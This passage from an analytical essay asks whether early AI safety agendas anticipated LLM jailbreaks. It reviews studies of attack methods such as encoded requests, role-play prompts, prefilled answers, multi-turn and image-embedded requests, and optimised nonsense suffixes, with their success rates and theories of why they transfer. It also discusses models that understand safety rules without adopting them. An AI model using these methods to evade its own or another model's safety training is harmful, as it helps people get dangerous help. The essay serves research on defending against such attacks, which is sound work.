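Emily Dinan and colleagues at Facebook addressed hostile users directly in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019). They motivated the work partly by citing *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, a paper about Tay. They started with a classifier that detects offensive messages, and paid people to write offensive messages that it would pass as safe. They retrained the classifier on its mistakes and had people attack the new version, collecting about 1,000 successful messages in each of three rounds. The retrained classifiers were considerably harder to fool, though the tests used the same kind of attacker working under the same rules.

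The classifier generated no text, so it was still a detector of the kind the 2021 agenda discusses. Jing Xu and colleagues, also at Facebook, extended the method to chatbots themselves in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). They paid workers to converse naturally with several chatbots and try to make the chatbots say something unsafe. This produced nearly 5,800 conversations, with each message labeled as offensive or not. Xu and colleagues used them to train a better safety classifier, which could make the chatbot change the subject when a conversation became unsafe.

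They also tried to do without the separate classifier by training the chatbot on unsafe conversations in which the right reply was to change the subject, an early form of safety training. Eleven months before the 2021 agenda, a single project thus had a chatbot that learned to decline, people who tried to persuade it to respond unsafely, and a plan to retrain it on their successful attempts.

These attacks differed from later jailbreaks mainly in their goal, which was to make the chatbot rude, bigoted or otherwise offensive. Nobody would have gone to it for help with a crime, because it offered conversation rather than expertise.

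### GPT-3 and misuse

GPT-3 was more useful to criminals. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), whose last author was Dario Amodei, introduced the model and included a section on potential misuses, including disinformation, spam, phishing and fraudulent essays. Brown and colleagues also tested how well people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones. For articles of about 200 words, participants were right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

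Brown and colleagues monitored online forums where people discussed misusing language models. After the release of GPT-2, they found much discussion but few experiments and no successful operations. They worried that people would misuse GPT-3 as it was, since it would continue a phishing email as readily as a recipe. OpenAI's main safeguard was to restrict access by keeping the model on its own servers and requiring customers to apply to use it.

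However, customers could pass that access on to the public. Latitude's text-adventure game, *AI Dungeon*, let players write almost anything and had GPT-3 continue the story. In April 2021, five months before the 2021 agenda appeared, Latitude hurriedly introduced a filter after OpenAI found that some players were generating sexual stories about children. Players complained that the filter also blocked innocent phrases, such as a mention of an eight-year-old laptop.

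### What the 2021 agenda cites

The 210 references in the first version of the 2021 agenda do not include Jia and Liang, the trigger study by Wallace and colleagues, either of the Facebook studies, or Carlini's own paper on extracting training data. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the GPT-3 paper for the model's unexpected abilities, such as arithmetic, not for its section on misuse.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) cites Microsoft's statement about Tay in the half of its Robustness section on rare events, where it suggests that researchers "defend adaptive systems against poisoned data encountered during deployment". The half on adversaries does not mention Tay. Poisoning fits what Tay learned from its users but not the messages it simply repeated, which required no learning. The placement is also odd because a crowd of users attacked Tay deliberately and the half on rare events deals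 with accidents, unless the main concern was the system's ability to adapt.

Hendrycks and colleagues put their references on attacks against language models under Monitoring, in a section on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a chosen signal. They cite work on planting backdoors in text generators and code-completion tools, and a 2021 paper on poisoning language systems whose first author, Eric Wallace, had also led the trigger study. They warn that a few crafted sentences posted to a site like Twitter could end up in a future model's training data. Jailbreaks differ in that they work on a finished model, without any tampering during training.

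For misuse in general, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* cites *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by 26 authors, including Steinhardt and Amodei. It also proposes that large research groups build a testbed to screen models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to "generate illegal or unethical forms of content". Such screening can show that a model is able to write this content. Xu and colleagues had gone further by hiring people to test whether a chatbot that had learned to avoid such content would produce it anyway.

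A short agenda cannot cite everything, but the authors certainly knew some of the missing work. Carlini had led one of the studies, and Steinhardt had written a paper with Liang the year before Liang's study with Jia. The omissions are better evidence of what the authors thought belonged under adversarial robustness, mostly images and malware, than of what they had read.

### What was still new after 2021

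By September 2021 nearly every component of a jailbreak had appeared, but no widely used product combined them. Anyone could talk to Tay, but it could not provide dangerous information. Facebook had trained its chatbots to change the subject, but the attackers were paid workers trying to elicit insults. GPT-3 had broad knowledge but no general training to refuse requests, and developers had to apply for access until November 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with broad knowledge, safety training and a free chat interface.

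The combination changed the attacker's incentives. Someone who wants instructions for a crime has a stronger motive to keep trying than someone who wants to hear a chatbot swear, and also has a reason to keep quiet about succeeding. Tay's failure was public within hours, so Microsoft could react at once, but a chat model gives its forbidden answer in a private conversation, and the developer may never notice. Refusals also gave people a definite obstacle to beat, and since millions of users shared the same model, a prompt that worked for one would often work for others.

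Studies of chatbots up to 2020 measured offensive speech. Hendrycks and colleagues went further in their agenda's passage on careful prompting, which also covered practical help with crimes, a problem that later became the larger one. The passage was behind the published attacks only in treating harmful content as a danger of future models, when chatbots were already producing offensive text.

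## Three views on whether jailbreaks were anticipated

Whether the 2016 and 2021 agendas anticipated jailbreaks depends on what counts as anticipating a failure. Imagine that somebody in 1985 had written about the future of email. They could have been right about spam in six ways:

- the failure: unwanted messages would fill people's inboxes
- the mechanism: a message costs so little to send that the sender profits even if almost nobody replies
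- the actor: advertisers and fraudsters would send most of it
- the kind of system: the trouble would come from open networks, where anyone can write to anyone
- a remedy that helps: filters would catch much of it
- persistence: spammers would adapt to the filters, and the problem would last for decades.

Someone could easily get one of these six right and miss the others. For jailbreaks, the mechanism and the remedy matter most to researchers choosing what to work on, while the actor and the kind of system matter more to a company deciding whether to release a model. Naming the failure is probably the least useful.

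One could conclude that the agendas anticipated jailbreaks, partly anticipated them, or did not anticipate them. Nobody seems to have defended any of these views in print for both agendas, so the case for each has to be drawn from the agendas and from later research on jailbreaks.

### The case that the agendas anticipated jailbreaks

The best evidence for this view concerns the mechanism behind jailbreaks. Amodei and colleagues warned that learned safety checks may fail silently on unfamiliar data. They also criticised the "implicit contract" behind most machine-learning systems, under which a system has to work well only if its inputs come from the same distribution as its training data. They called this contract extremely brittle, because the condition rarely holds and is difficult to check. A developer who took this criticism seriously would have expected refusals to hold for requests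 like those in safety training, but would not have promised that they would hold for other requests.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) explained jailbreaks in similar terms, attributing the failures of safety training to competing objectives and to mismatched generalization, which they defined using distributions. Steinhardt had co-written both agendas, so he evidently found the language of distributions useful for the new failure. Others have used it too. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks, locates mismatched generalization especially in "long-tail" domains where safety training is limited, and Liu and colleagues write that language models still produce inappropriate content under distribution shift despite substantial work on alignment.

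There is also some evidence on whether the agendas anticipated that jailbreaks would persist after fixes. Amodei and colleagues conceded that ad hoc fixes could handle many safety problems of the time, but thought that more autonomous systems would need a unified approach. They were thinking of machines that act, though the remark suits chat models well. When Wei and colleagues tested Claude v1.3, a 2023 model from Anthropic, there were signs that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack failed, and the model even refused a harmless request in the same format. But for each of 32 harmful requests, at least one of the study's 28 attacks succeeded, so the training had apparently taught the model to recognise only one style of attack.

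In a later talk, *Paradigms and Robustness*, Wei reported a lot of progress from having models reason more, though he said the models were still far from perfect.

The 2016 account of the mechanism lacks an important part. Amodei and colleagues assumed a single training distribution, p₀, and worried that a model would perform badly outside it. But a jailbroken model often performs very well, only without its usual caution. Wei and colleagues explained this by the gap between pretraining and safety training, which has no counterpart in the 2016 agenda.

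### Whether the label "distribution shift" is empty

The main objection to giving the agendas this much credit is that "distribution shift" applies to every possible attack. Any set of attack prompts defines a distribution p* that draws each prompt equally often. Unless the safety-training data had exactly that distribution, p* differs from p₀, and the attack counts as distribution shift by definition.

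The same construction works for prompts that the model correctly refuses. It even works for a single prompt copied from the training data, since a distribution that always returns that prompt is different from one that returns many. If every set of test prompts counts as shifted, then learning that a set is shifted leaves the probability of failure where it was:

P(failure | shift) = P(failure).

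A developer who hears only that the model may fail under distribution shift learns little more than that the model is imperfect, and doesn't know which prompts to worry about.

Liu and colleagues make a related complaint that earlier research often treated the link between distribution shift and AI safety as an informal analogy between two general concepts. They try to improve on this by grouping shifts by cause and using formal definitions to connect each cause to a particular safety problem.

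The objection is right about the label alone, but a claim about which inputs will fail can be tested. Let d(x) be the distance of a prompt x from the safety-training data, by a measure the researcher must choose before seeing the results, and let c(x) be how well the model handles harmless requests written in the same manner as x. Mismatched generalization predicts that failures will be most common where both d(x) and c(x) are high. Where c(x) is low, the model cannot understand the prompt well enough to give a useful answer, so strangeness alone does not help the attacker. If the model fails just as often on familiar prompts as on unfamiliar ones, unfamiliarity is not the cause.

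Researchers have made claims of this kind. Wei and colleagues used their two mechanisms to design new jailbreaks, then changed the supposedly essential part of some of them to see whether they stopped working. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, focus on a narrower failure, in which a model's safety does not carry over between inputs with the same meaning. This is easy to test in principle, by putting one harmful request in two forms and comparing the refusal rates. They also require the attacks they study to be explainable and to transfer between models and harmful goals, which makes it harder to build a theory on a few unusual cases.

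The explanation remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two mechanisms a prominent hypothesis and adds that the reasons for some failures "remain insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still sets out to test whether attacks that a model resists individually can succeed in combination, on the theory that the combination is less like anything in safety training.

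This reply gives the mechanism some content, but the later researchers deserve most of the credit for making it testable. Amodei and colleagues warned about data that differ "sufficiently" from the training data but did not say how to measure that difference between two pieces of text. They did ask for models that detect when inputs are too unfamiliar to handle reliably, which suggests a test. If jailbreaks work mainly because they are unfamiliar, a detector of unusual inputs trained without examples of attacks should flag many of them while letting ordinary requests through.

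### The case that the agendas anticipated jailbreaks in part

The 2021 agenda anticipates the attacker much better than the 2016 agenda does. The attacker in *Jailbroken* has only a chat window. He cannot see the model's parameters or training data, or change the developer's standing instructions, but he can adjust each prompt in light of earlier answers. Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for research on a very similar threat model. They also suggested defences that change while a system is in use, to keep up with adaptive attackers.

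The 2021 agenda's example of malware that evades a detector also fits some of the safeguards on chat models. Developers often supplement safety training with separate filters that screen prompts and answers, and a user who gets a forbidden request past such a filter has evaded a detector, as the malware author does. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter less capable than the chat model may miss messages that only the chat model can read. They conclude that safeguards may have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call "safety-capability parity".

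The comparison works less well for the chat model itself. An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the classifier gives a wrong label, however confused the classifier is. Wei and colleagues sorted chat model responses into refusals, relevant answers to the harmful request, and unclear cases, and counted only the relevant answers as successful attacks. A prompt that only confuses the model is useless to someone who wants instructions. Unlike malware authors, who only have to keep their own program working, a jailbreaker has to defeat one learned behaviour while leaving the other abilities of the developer's model intact. Research on misled classifiers offered little practice in preventing this kind of attack.

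The 2021 agenda has a mixed record on whether adversarial weaknesses would persist. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, says the safety community had often assumed that adversarial robustness would be solved naturally. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, described the weaknesses as longstanding and wrote that attackers of machine-learning systems had a large advantage over defenders. Yet they gave adversarial robustness the middle of three tractability grades, which meant they expected researchers to make reliable and continual progress. Developers have made progress on jailbreaks, but not enough to stop a determined attacker reliably.

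### The case that the agendas did not anticipate jailbreaks

A sceptic can accept the point about the mechanism and still think the agendas missed the distinctive features of jailbreaks, starting with the attacker, a subject the 2016 agenda left to other researchers.

A deeper difference is that robustness research tries to prevent mistakes, and a jailbroken model need not make any. Wei and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from most earlier attacks because they "elicit unsafe capabilities rather than cause model errors". If a chat model explains how to make a poison, the explanation may be accurate and clear, which would count as success by the standard applied to a speech recogniser. The harm comes from a user who wanted the information for a bad purpose, so a jailbreak looks more like misuse of a working product than an accident.

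One can answer that the model did make a mistake, because it should have refused. If a researcher defines the loss as 1 when the model complies with a harmful request and 0 otherwise, jailbreaks are errors like any others. This is reasonable, and most researchers measure jailbreaks this way, but the loss then depends on the developer's policy about which requests are harmful. In *Paradigms and Robustness*, Wei gives the example of questions about how people did dangerous things in the past, which may be questions about history or indirect requests for instructions. If the policy is unclear about such a question, making the model more robust will not settle what it should do.

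Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, come closest to publishing such a verdict, although they were not writing about jailbreaks. They compared three of the five problems in the 2016 agenda with real cases.

They chose two fatal car crashes to illustrate safe exploration, which concerns the harm a system may do while it is learning. Both cars had a human safeguard that was meant to prevent such harm but failed. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. News reports focused on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board instead blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", because managers could review their test drivers' behavior but rarely did. In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla driver could have overridden the car's automatic system but had come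 to rely on it too much.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when good feedback is hard to get, with a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. A hospital in Houston had spent $62 million on it. Privacy laws kept its developers from getting patient records, so they used medical guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug proved very effective, the system did not revise its advice, because too few patients had taken the drug for the data to count. Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations that led to a lawsuit over customers' private viewing records.

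They conclude that real failures can differ significantly from what safety researchers' taxonomies suggest. In their view, researchers pay too much attention to what the developer controls, such as the reward and the training conditions, and too little to users, institutions and people with less power. They recommend working from case studies of actual failures. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) later made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report.

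This criticism supports the sceptic's view, since a jailbreak is an interaction with a user and the 2016 agenda left out Tay as a case study. But Raji and Dobbe did not examine deliberate attacks on a model or distribution shift, which is the most relevant of the five problems to jailbreaks. Their paper came out in 2024 but cites nothing later than 2020. A few selected cases can show that a taxonomy is incomplete, but not that it omits most of what matters. Jailbreaks also have a large technical component. A model that refuses a request in one wording and grants it in another has a fault that better management would not remove, though better monitoring might catch the person exploiting it.

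### Whether jailbreaks show misalignment

Some writers on AI alignment argue that jailbreaks show the models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what their developers intended. These writers reject the idea that a jailbreak is just misuse of a sound product.

The argument concerns simple, uncontroversial rules, such as not helping someone to poison people. A capable chat model has read a lot about why poisoning is wrong, and it can usually say that a request for help with it is harmful. Its developers have also spent years training it to refuse. Yet changes of wording or format that would not fool a person have often been enough to get an answer. According to this argument, the model understood the rule but did not adopt it, and instead learned narrower habits that happened to produce refusals on the training examples.

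One reply is that decent people can be tricked too. If a user invents circumstances in which answering would be right, a model with good values may answer because it fails to detect the falsehood. This is plausible for jailbreaks that rely on a false story, but it does not explain those that change only the form of a request and include no false claims.

Another reply is that the helpful assistant is only one of many characters a language model can play. Some jailbreaks may work by getting the model to play a different one, so the assistant character could be well aligned even though the model's output is not. That may be a good account of what happens inside the model, but the developer is still responsible for whatever the product writes.

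Behaviour alone may not show whether a model has the wrong aims or applies the right ones badly, because almost any failure of competence can be redescribed as success at a slightly different goal. Jailbreaks are fairly good evidence that safety training has not produced a general rule against causing harm, but weaker evidence about what, if anything, the model is pursuing instead.

If the argument is right, it changes where to look for jailbreaks in the agendas. Amodei and colleagues treated distribution shift and wrong objectives as separate problems. On this account, a jailbreak involves both, because too little data led the model to learn the wrong objective.

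The 2021 agenda contains more relevant material, though not under Robustness. In the part on alignment, Hendrycks and colleagues remark that sociopaths can be intelligent and morally aware without being inclined to act morally, and they warn that a system may know human values without acting on them. Elsewhere they note that language models sometimes give worse answers than they know how to give. Both passages describe a model whose behaviour falls short of its knowledge, which is the feature of jailbreaks that the sceptic says robustness research overlooked. However, neither passage is about refusing requests or about users who attack a model.

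### Points of disagreement

The dispute about the mechanism is partly empirical. The 2016 agenda's warning about silent failures was a good guide if most jailbreaks succeed because the prompt is unfamiliar, but a poorer one if most succeed because of competing objectives, since helpfulness and safety can conflict even when a prompt uses ordinary language. Wei and colleagues trace that conflict to the training objective, which encourages safe answers but also penalises the model for straying too far from its pretrained behaviour. They therefore do not expect larger models or more data to remove it. Their most effective attacks used both mechanisms, so it will be hard to say how much each contributes.

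The views also differ on whether robustness to unfamiliar inputs extends to jailbreaks. If jailbreaks are one more kind of unfamiliar input, training a model to cope with spelling mistakes, unusual formats and less common languages should make it harder to jailbreak. A sceptic would expect less benefit and perhaps some harm, because a model that understands more unusual messages can also understand more disguised requests. Wei and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-4 answered disguised requests that the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand.

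An agenda deserves more credit if the work it recommended turned out to help. A developer following the 2016 agenda would broaden the training data and have the model recognise unfamiliar inputs, and one following the 2021 agenda would also defend against unforeseen attackers and monitor for malicious users. Someone who regards jailbreaks mainly as misuse would focus more on who has access to a model and what happens to people caught abusing it. A company can use all of these measures, but they have different drawbacks and may not work equally well.

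A final question is whether harmless change and deliberate attack belong in one category. An earlier version of *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* suggests that some jailbreaks belong to the same class of weakness as chat models' poorer safety in languages with little training data and superhuman Go programs' losses to one particular strategy. The Go programs lose to someone trying to exploit them. An attacker may likewise choose a language because the chat model is less safe in it, but a person who speaks that language may run into the same weakness by accident.

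## Whether jailbreaks succeed because the prompt is unfamiliar

The 2016 agenda's warning about distribution shift explains a jailbreak only if the model fails because the prompt is unlike its safety training data. *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei and colleagues, again including Steinhardt, was the first systematic attempt to find out when that happens. It appeared about seven months after ChatGPT's release.

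### The two mechanisms in *Jailbroken*

A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt where refusing would mean producing implausible text or disobeying a harmless-looking instruction. The model then has to do badly on one objective, and sometimes that objective is safety. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives, and it can happen even when the prompt is written entirely in plain English.

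Of the two mechanisms, only mismatched generalization is distribution shift. For example, a large model learns from the web to read encoded text, but its safety training probably includes few or no harmful requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main set of 32 harmful requests came from the two companies' own safety tests, so the developers had already tried to stop their models from answering them. The researchers put each request to each model in 30 ways, including unaltered, and judged the responses by hand. The table shows the share of requests that received a relevant answer.

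| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3% | 0% |
| Request and answer both encoded | 34% | 38% |
| Only the request encoded | 9% | 0% |
| Rules that make a refusal hard to word | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| A combination of both mechanisms | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

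With 32 requests, each one counts for about three percentage points, so small differences mean little. The reversed rules are a good control because they have the same unusual layout as the originals. If the layout alone had been enough, both versions should have worked. Only the rules that made refusal harder worked, which supports the competing-objectives explanation.

The evidence for mismatched generalization is less clear-cut. GPT-4 answered three of the 32 requests when only the request was encoded, and one when it was unaltered. The attack worked much better when the answer had to be encoded too. Wei and colleagues infer that the opening words of an answer influence whether the model goes on to refuse. They point out that some of their other attacks, which they had classed under competing objectives, exploit the same property. So even in their main example of an unfamiliar prompt,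 the unfamiliar input seems to explain only part of the attack's success.

The researchers repeated the three strongest attacks on 317 further requests. GPT-4 had written these requests, and neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer them unaltered. The researchers did not look at this set until they had collected the data. The best combination from the first test succeeded on 93% of the new requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, so its success was not limited to the original 32 requests.

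### The argument about scale

Wei and colleagues did not expect larger models or more data to solve either problem. They thought mismatched generalization could get worse, because a more capable model can understand more kinds of prompts, and safety training has to cover all of them.

Wei and colleagues had some evidence that a more capable model can be more vulnerable to encoded requests. When they gave such requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it could not read the requests, and only 3% were relevant answers. GPT-4 could read them and answered 34%. When the requests were written in a simple cipher, 62% of GPT-4's responses were still unclear, but Wei and colleagues suggested that its successor might learn to follow instructions written that way.

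But the popular role-play prompt succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it worked for 97% of requests. The models also differed in their safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size or show that larger models are easier to jailbreak overall. It supports the modest claim that scale alone is not enough to prevent jailbreaks. The paper allows that safety training might work if it improves along with a model's abilities.

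Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' safety-training data and acknowledged that they had confirmed their hypotheses only indirectly, so their claim that an encoded request was unfamiliar to GPT-4's safety training is a reasonable guess.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Jailbreaks can be sorted by whether pretraining and safety training included similar prompts.

A jailbreak prompt can be familiar from both pretraining and safety training. For example, a user might ask a harmful question in plain English and claim to need the answer for research. The web is full of such language, and developers have had years to add these pretexts to their safety training. If the model declines the bare question but answers it with the pretext, competing objectives explain the failure better than unfamiliarity does.

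But a prompt in plain English can still be unfamiliar to the model. The role-play prompt that succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 failed every time with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic seems to have trained on harmful role play. If conflicting objectives were enough for a jailbreak to succeed, training on more examples should not have stopped the attack so completely. GPT-4 may have been vulnerable partly because its safety training included too little role play.

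Some jailbreaks use encoded text or other forms that a model learned to read in pretraining but that safety training largely left out. These jailbreaks are the best evidence for mismatched generalization, and so for the view that jailbreaks are failures under distribution shift.

Some attackers use a program to search for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to answer a harmful request when added to it. The string often looks like nonsense and resembles nothing in pretraining or safety training. This is distribution shift in the broad sense, but it fits mismatched generalization poorly. Mismatched generalization involves an ability that the model has and its safety training failed to cover, and the model has no ability to read these strings.

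The program selected the successful string from countless equally strange ones for its effect on a model. If strangeness were enough, any random string would work and the attacker would not need to search. The same weakness lets attackers fool image classifiers with tiny changes to a picture.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, by Carlos Peláez-González and colleagues at the University of Granada, puts this weakness in its own category, adversarial robustness, alongside mismatched generalization, competing objectives and mixed attacks. They say mismatched generalization occurs when safety training does not cover parts of the pretraining data, and poor adversarial robustness occurs when it covers harmful requests too thinly. No coverage and thin coverage differ in degree, so the two categories are hard to separate in practice.

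Their adversarial robustness category also covers more than nonsense strings, since 11 of its 18 text-only methods produce readable text. A program that rewrites a request many times may arrive at the sort of pretext a person would have invented, and that pretext may work for the same reason a person's would. To that extent, they group methods by how an attacker found the prompt rather than by why the model failed.

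The two papers also classify closely related attacks differently. Wei and colleagues classify attacks that get the model to begin its answer in a certain way as competing objectives. Peláez-González and colleagues classify attacks in which the attacker writes the beginning of the answer as mismatched generalization, because models that learn to refuse at the start of an answer may still complete one that is under way. Both explanations could be right, since a half-written harmful answer may be rare in safety training, and breaking it off may conflict with the model's training to continue text plausibly.

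### Changing the form but not the meaning

Broomfield and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliarity more cleanly by comparing requests with the same meaning. They left out attacks based on competing objectives because a pretext or a new persona can change what the prompt means.

One experiment used 4,136 harmful instructions, each in six versions that varied the required form of the output and whether the user sent everything in one message or spread it over several. Across eight models, the average attack success rate was 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for several. These averages are close, but the format mattered more for some individual attacks. On Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when spread over several messages, 8.3% worked only as a single message, and the other half worked both ways.

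Mismatched generalization only partly explains these success rates. The researchers also added a sentence to every instruction suggesting how a harmful answer might begin, which Wei and colleagues would regard as a use of competing objectives. Both forms of the conversation include this sentence, so comparing them is still fair.

A second experiment tested 500 harmful instructions on six models that accept pictures. With plain English text, the success rate was between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. Putting the same words in a picture raised the rate from 3% to 72% on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash but lowered it from 9% to 3% on GPT-4o Mini. An unfamiliar form can make a large difference, but it does not always help the attacker.

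Broomfield and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt in plain English, then blocked the original if the model refused the rewritten version. The success rate of two of the strongest picture attacks fell from 44% to 6%. GPT-4o had evidently learned to decline most of these requests but failed to do so when they took an unusual form. Mismatched generalization predicts this drop, which is better evidence for that explanation than a high success rate alone.

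Two other findings show the limits of this explanation. One Claude Sonnet model refused about 69% of harmless requests in these unusual formats, so safety training can also generalize too far. And when the researchers put instructions in less common languages into pictures, the models understood only about 3% of them, so an attack can fail because the prompt is too unfamiliar for the model to read.

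The study counted a response as a success if it engaged with the harmful request at all in any run, so its rates are higher than a stricter standard would give. The comparisons between forms are more informative than the rates.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* offers combined attacks as further evidence for mismatched generalization. But combining attacks can both make a prompt less familiar and increase the conflict between the model's objectives, as the strongest combinations in *Jailbroken* did, so a combination's success does not establish which caused it. To separate the two, an experiment would have to make prompts less familiar without increasing that conflict.

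### Why jailbreaks work on more than one model

A jailbreak transfers if a prompt that works on one model also works on another. If jailbreaks exploited accidental gaps in each developer's safety training, there would be little reason to expect them to transfer between different developers' models.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, examined how jailbreaks transfer among 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses per prompt from each model. An automated judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was.

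They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents *harmless* prompts. As a model reads a prompt, it produces a long list of numbers, called a representation, that it uses to work out a response. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, the researchers found the 100 others with the closest representations in a given model. If G and G′ are the resulting sets of neighbour pairs for two models, their similarity is

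m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the number of neighbour pairs that both models have, divided by the number that at least one has. Identical sets give 1, and sets with nothing in common give 0.

Jailbreaks that were strong on one model reliably transferred to highly similar models. They also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so similarity seems to have been sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

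To go beyond a correlation, Angell and colleagues made models more alike through distillation, training a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added 5,120 examples of the student's own refusals to preserve its safety training, but included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. In one of the three pairs they tested, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models shared about 59 of each prompt's 100 neighbours on average, up from about 44.

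In all three pairs, the prompts that worked best on the student were more likely to work on the teacher after distillation. New attacks optimised against the distilled student also transferred better than attacks optimised against the original student. Angell and colleagues conclude that the deeper problem is how models represent their inputs, not merely that safety training fails to generalise.

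Because the teacher and the set of 10,329 prompts stayed fixed, better transfer means that the student became more useful for finding weaknesses the teacher already had. Surprisingly, harmless answers were enough for this. A simple account based on gaps in the safety data does not predict this result, because the student learned nothing about the teacher's safety data.

The result does not rule out unfamiliarity as a cause, however. Safety training may teach a model to refuse prompts that it represents in certain ways. Whether a prompt succeeds would then depend on how the model represents it, and the student learns some of its representations from the teacher's harmless answers. A prompt could therefore be unfamiliar to the model even though its wording looks ordinary to a person. The distribution-shift explanation would hold only if distance from the safety data were measured in the model's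 representations, and the wording of that data would not be enough to predict which prompts succeed.

The distillation result may have a simpler explanation, which is that attacks transferred better because the models behaved more alike. Distillation trained Angell and colleagues' student models to answer as their teachers do, and the similar internal representations may have been a by-product. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves, in a simple setting, that two networks can give the same outputs for the same inputs while using different internal representations. Any input that fools one such network must also fool the other, but an attack that changes the representations directly need not transfer. In the paper's experiments, attacks on the representations jailbroke the language models they were made for but did not work on others.

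### Personas, ciphers and nonsense strings

A later version of the distillation study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that prompts that give the model a persona transfer far more often than ciphers. It attributes this to natural-language attacks exploiting representations that models share, while ciphers exploit peculiarities of individual models. If so, the jailbreaks that transfer best look more like ordinary text than ciphers do, which counts against unfamiliarity as a general explanation.

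This finding is qualitative, and it may have another cause. The 20 models had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters, and the smallest probably cannot read many ciphers. A cipher jailbreak cannot transfer to a model that does not understand the cipher, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's unclear responses to encoded text suggest. To learn much about shared representations, researchers would have to compare transfer only among models that can follow harmless instructions in the same cipher.

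Nonsense strings do not fit neatly into the contrast either. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these strings, though not natural language, often work on requests and models they were not optimised for. Research on images suggests a reason. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that different models tend to learn similar fragile features, meaning patterns that help them classify ordinary pictures but that an attacker can easily manipulate. However, Angell and colleagues describe this transfer as inconsistent, especially when the target model has had heavy safety training.

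Very different jailbreaks may also have similar effects inside a model. *jailbreak steering generalization*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes experiments on four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type of jailbreak, the researchers measured the average difference between a model's internal activity on requests with the jailbreak and on the same requests without it. They then used this difference to adjust the model's activity as it responded. An adjustment derived from one group of jailbreaks helped prevent jailbreaks from other groups.

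This suggests that unfamiliar forms and conflicting instructions can both weaken the same internal tendency to refuse, so unfamiliarity would be one of several causes of the failure. The evidence for a single shared mechanism is suggestive at best, because the experiments used small, older models, and an adjustment that makes a model more cautious in general might also block many attacks that work in different ways.

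### A statistical argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) analyze the question mathematically. They divide a prompt into a concept, c, which is what the user asks about, and a query, q, which is how the user asks. An attacker may change q but not c. For example, wrapping a harmful request in a role-play story changes the query but keeps the concept the same.

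One of their results concerns pretraining. Let α be the share of prompts in the training distribution that have a harmful concept, and let the loss measure how far the model's answers differ from those found in the world, on a scale from 0 to 1. In simplified form, the result is

average loss on harmful prompts ≤ (training loss + ϱ) / α,

where ϱ allows for the difference between the training examples and new prompts from the same distribution. If the numerator is 0.01 and harmful prompts make up a tenth of the total, the loss on harmful prompts is at most 0.1. The model must therefore imitate harmful text rather well. If they make up only a thousandth, the limit is 10, which says nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1.

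A pretrained model produces harmful answers to ordinary requests because it has learned its training data well, not because of a distribution shift. Safety training has to suppress an ability the model already has.

Su and colleagues then argue that some jailbreak will always exist after safety training. Their argument depends on several assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query affects only how likely each one is.
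- The model gives meaningful answers to all plausible prompts, including kinds that never appeared in its training data.
- Safety training does not eliminate the harmful answers that the model learned in pretraining.

The argument relies heavily on the last assumption. To support it, Su and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers obtained varied harmful answers to direct requests just by changing the settings that control how a model picks its words. These results count against the view that jailbreaks depend on unfamiliar prompts, because the prompts were ordinary. However, people who use a chat model through its normal interface usually cannot change these settings.

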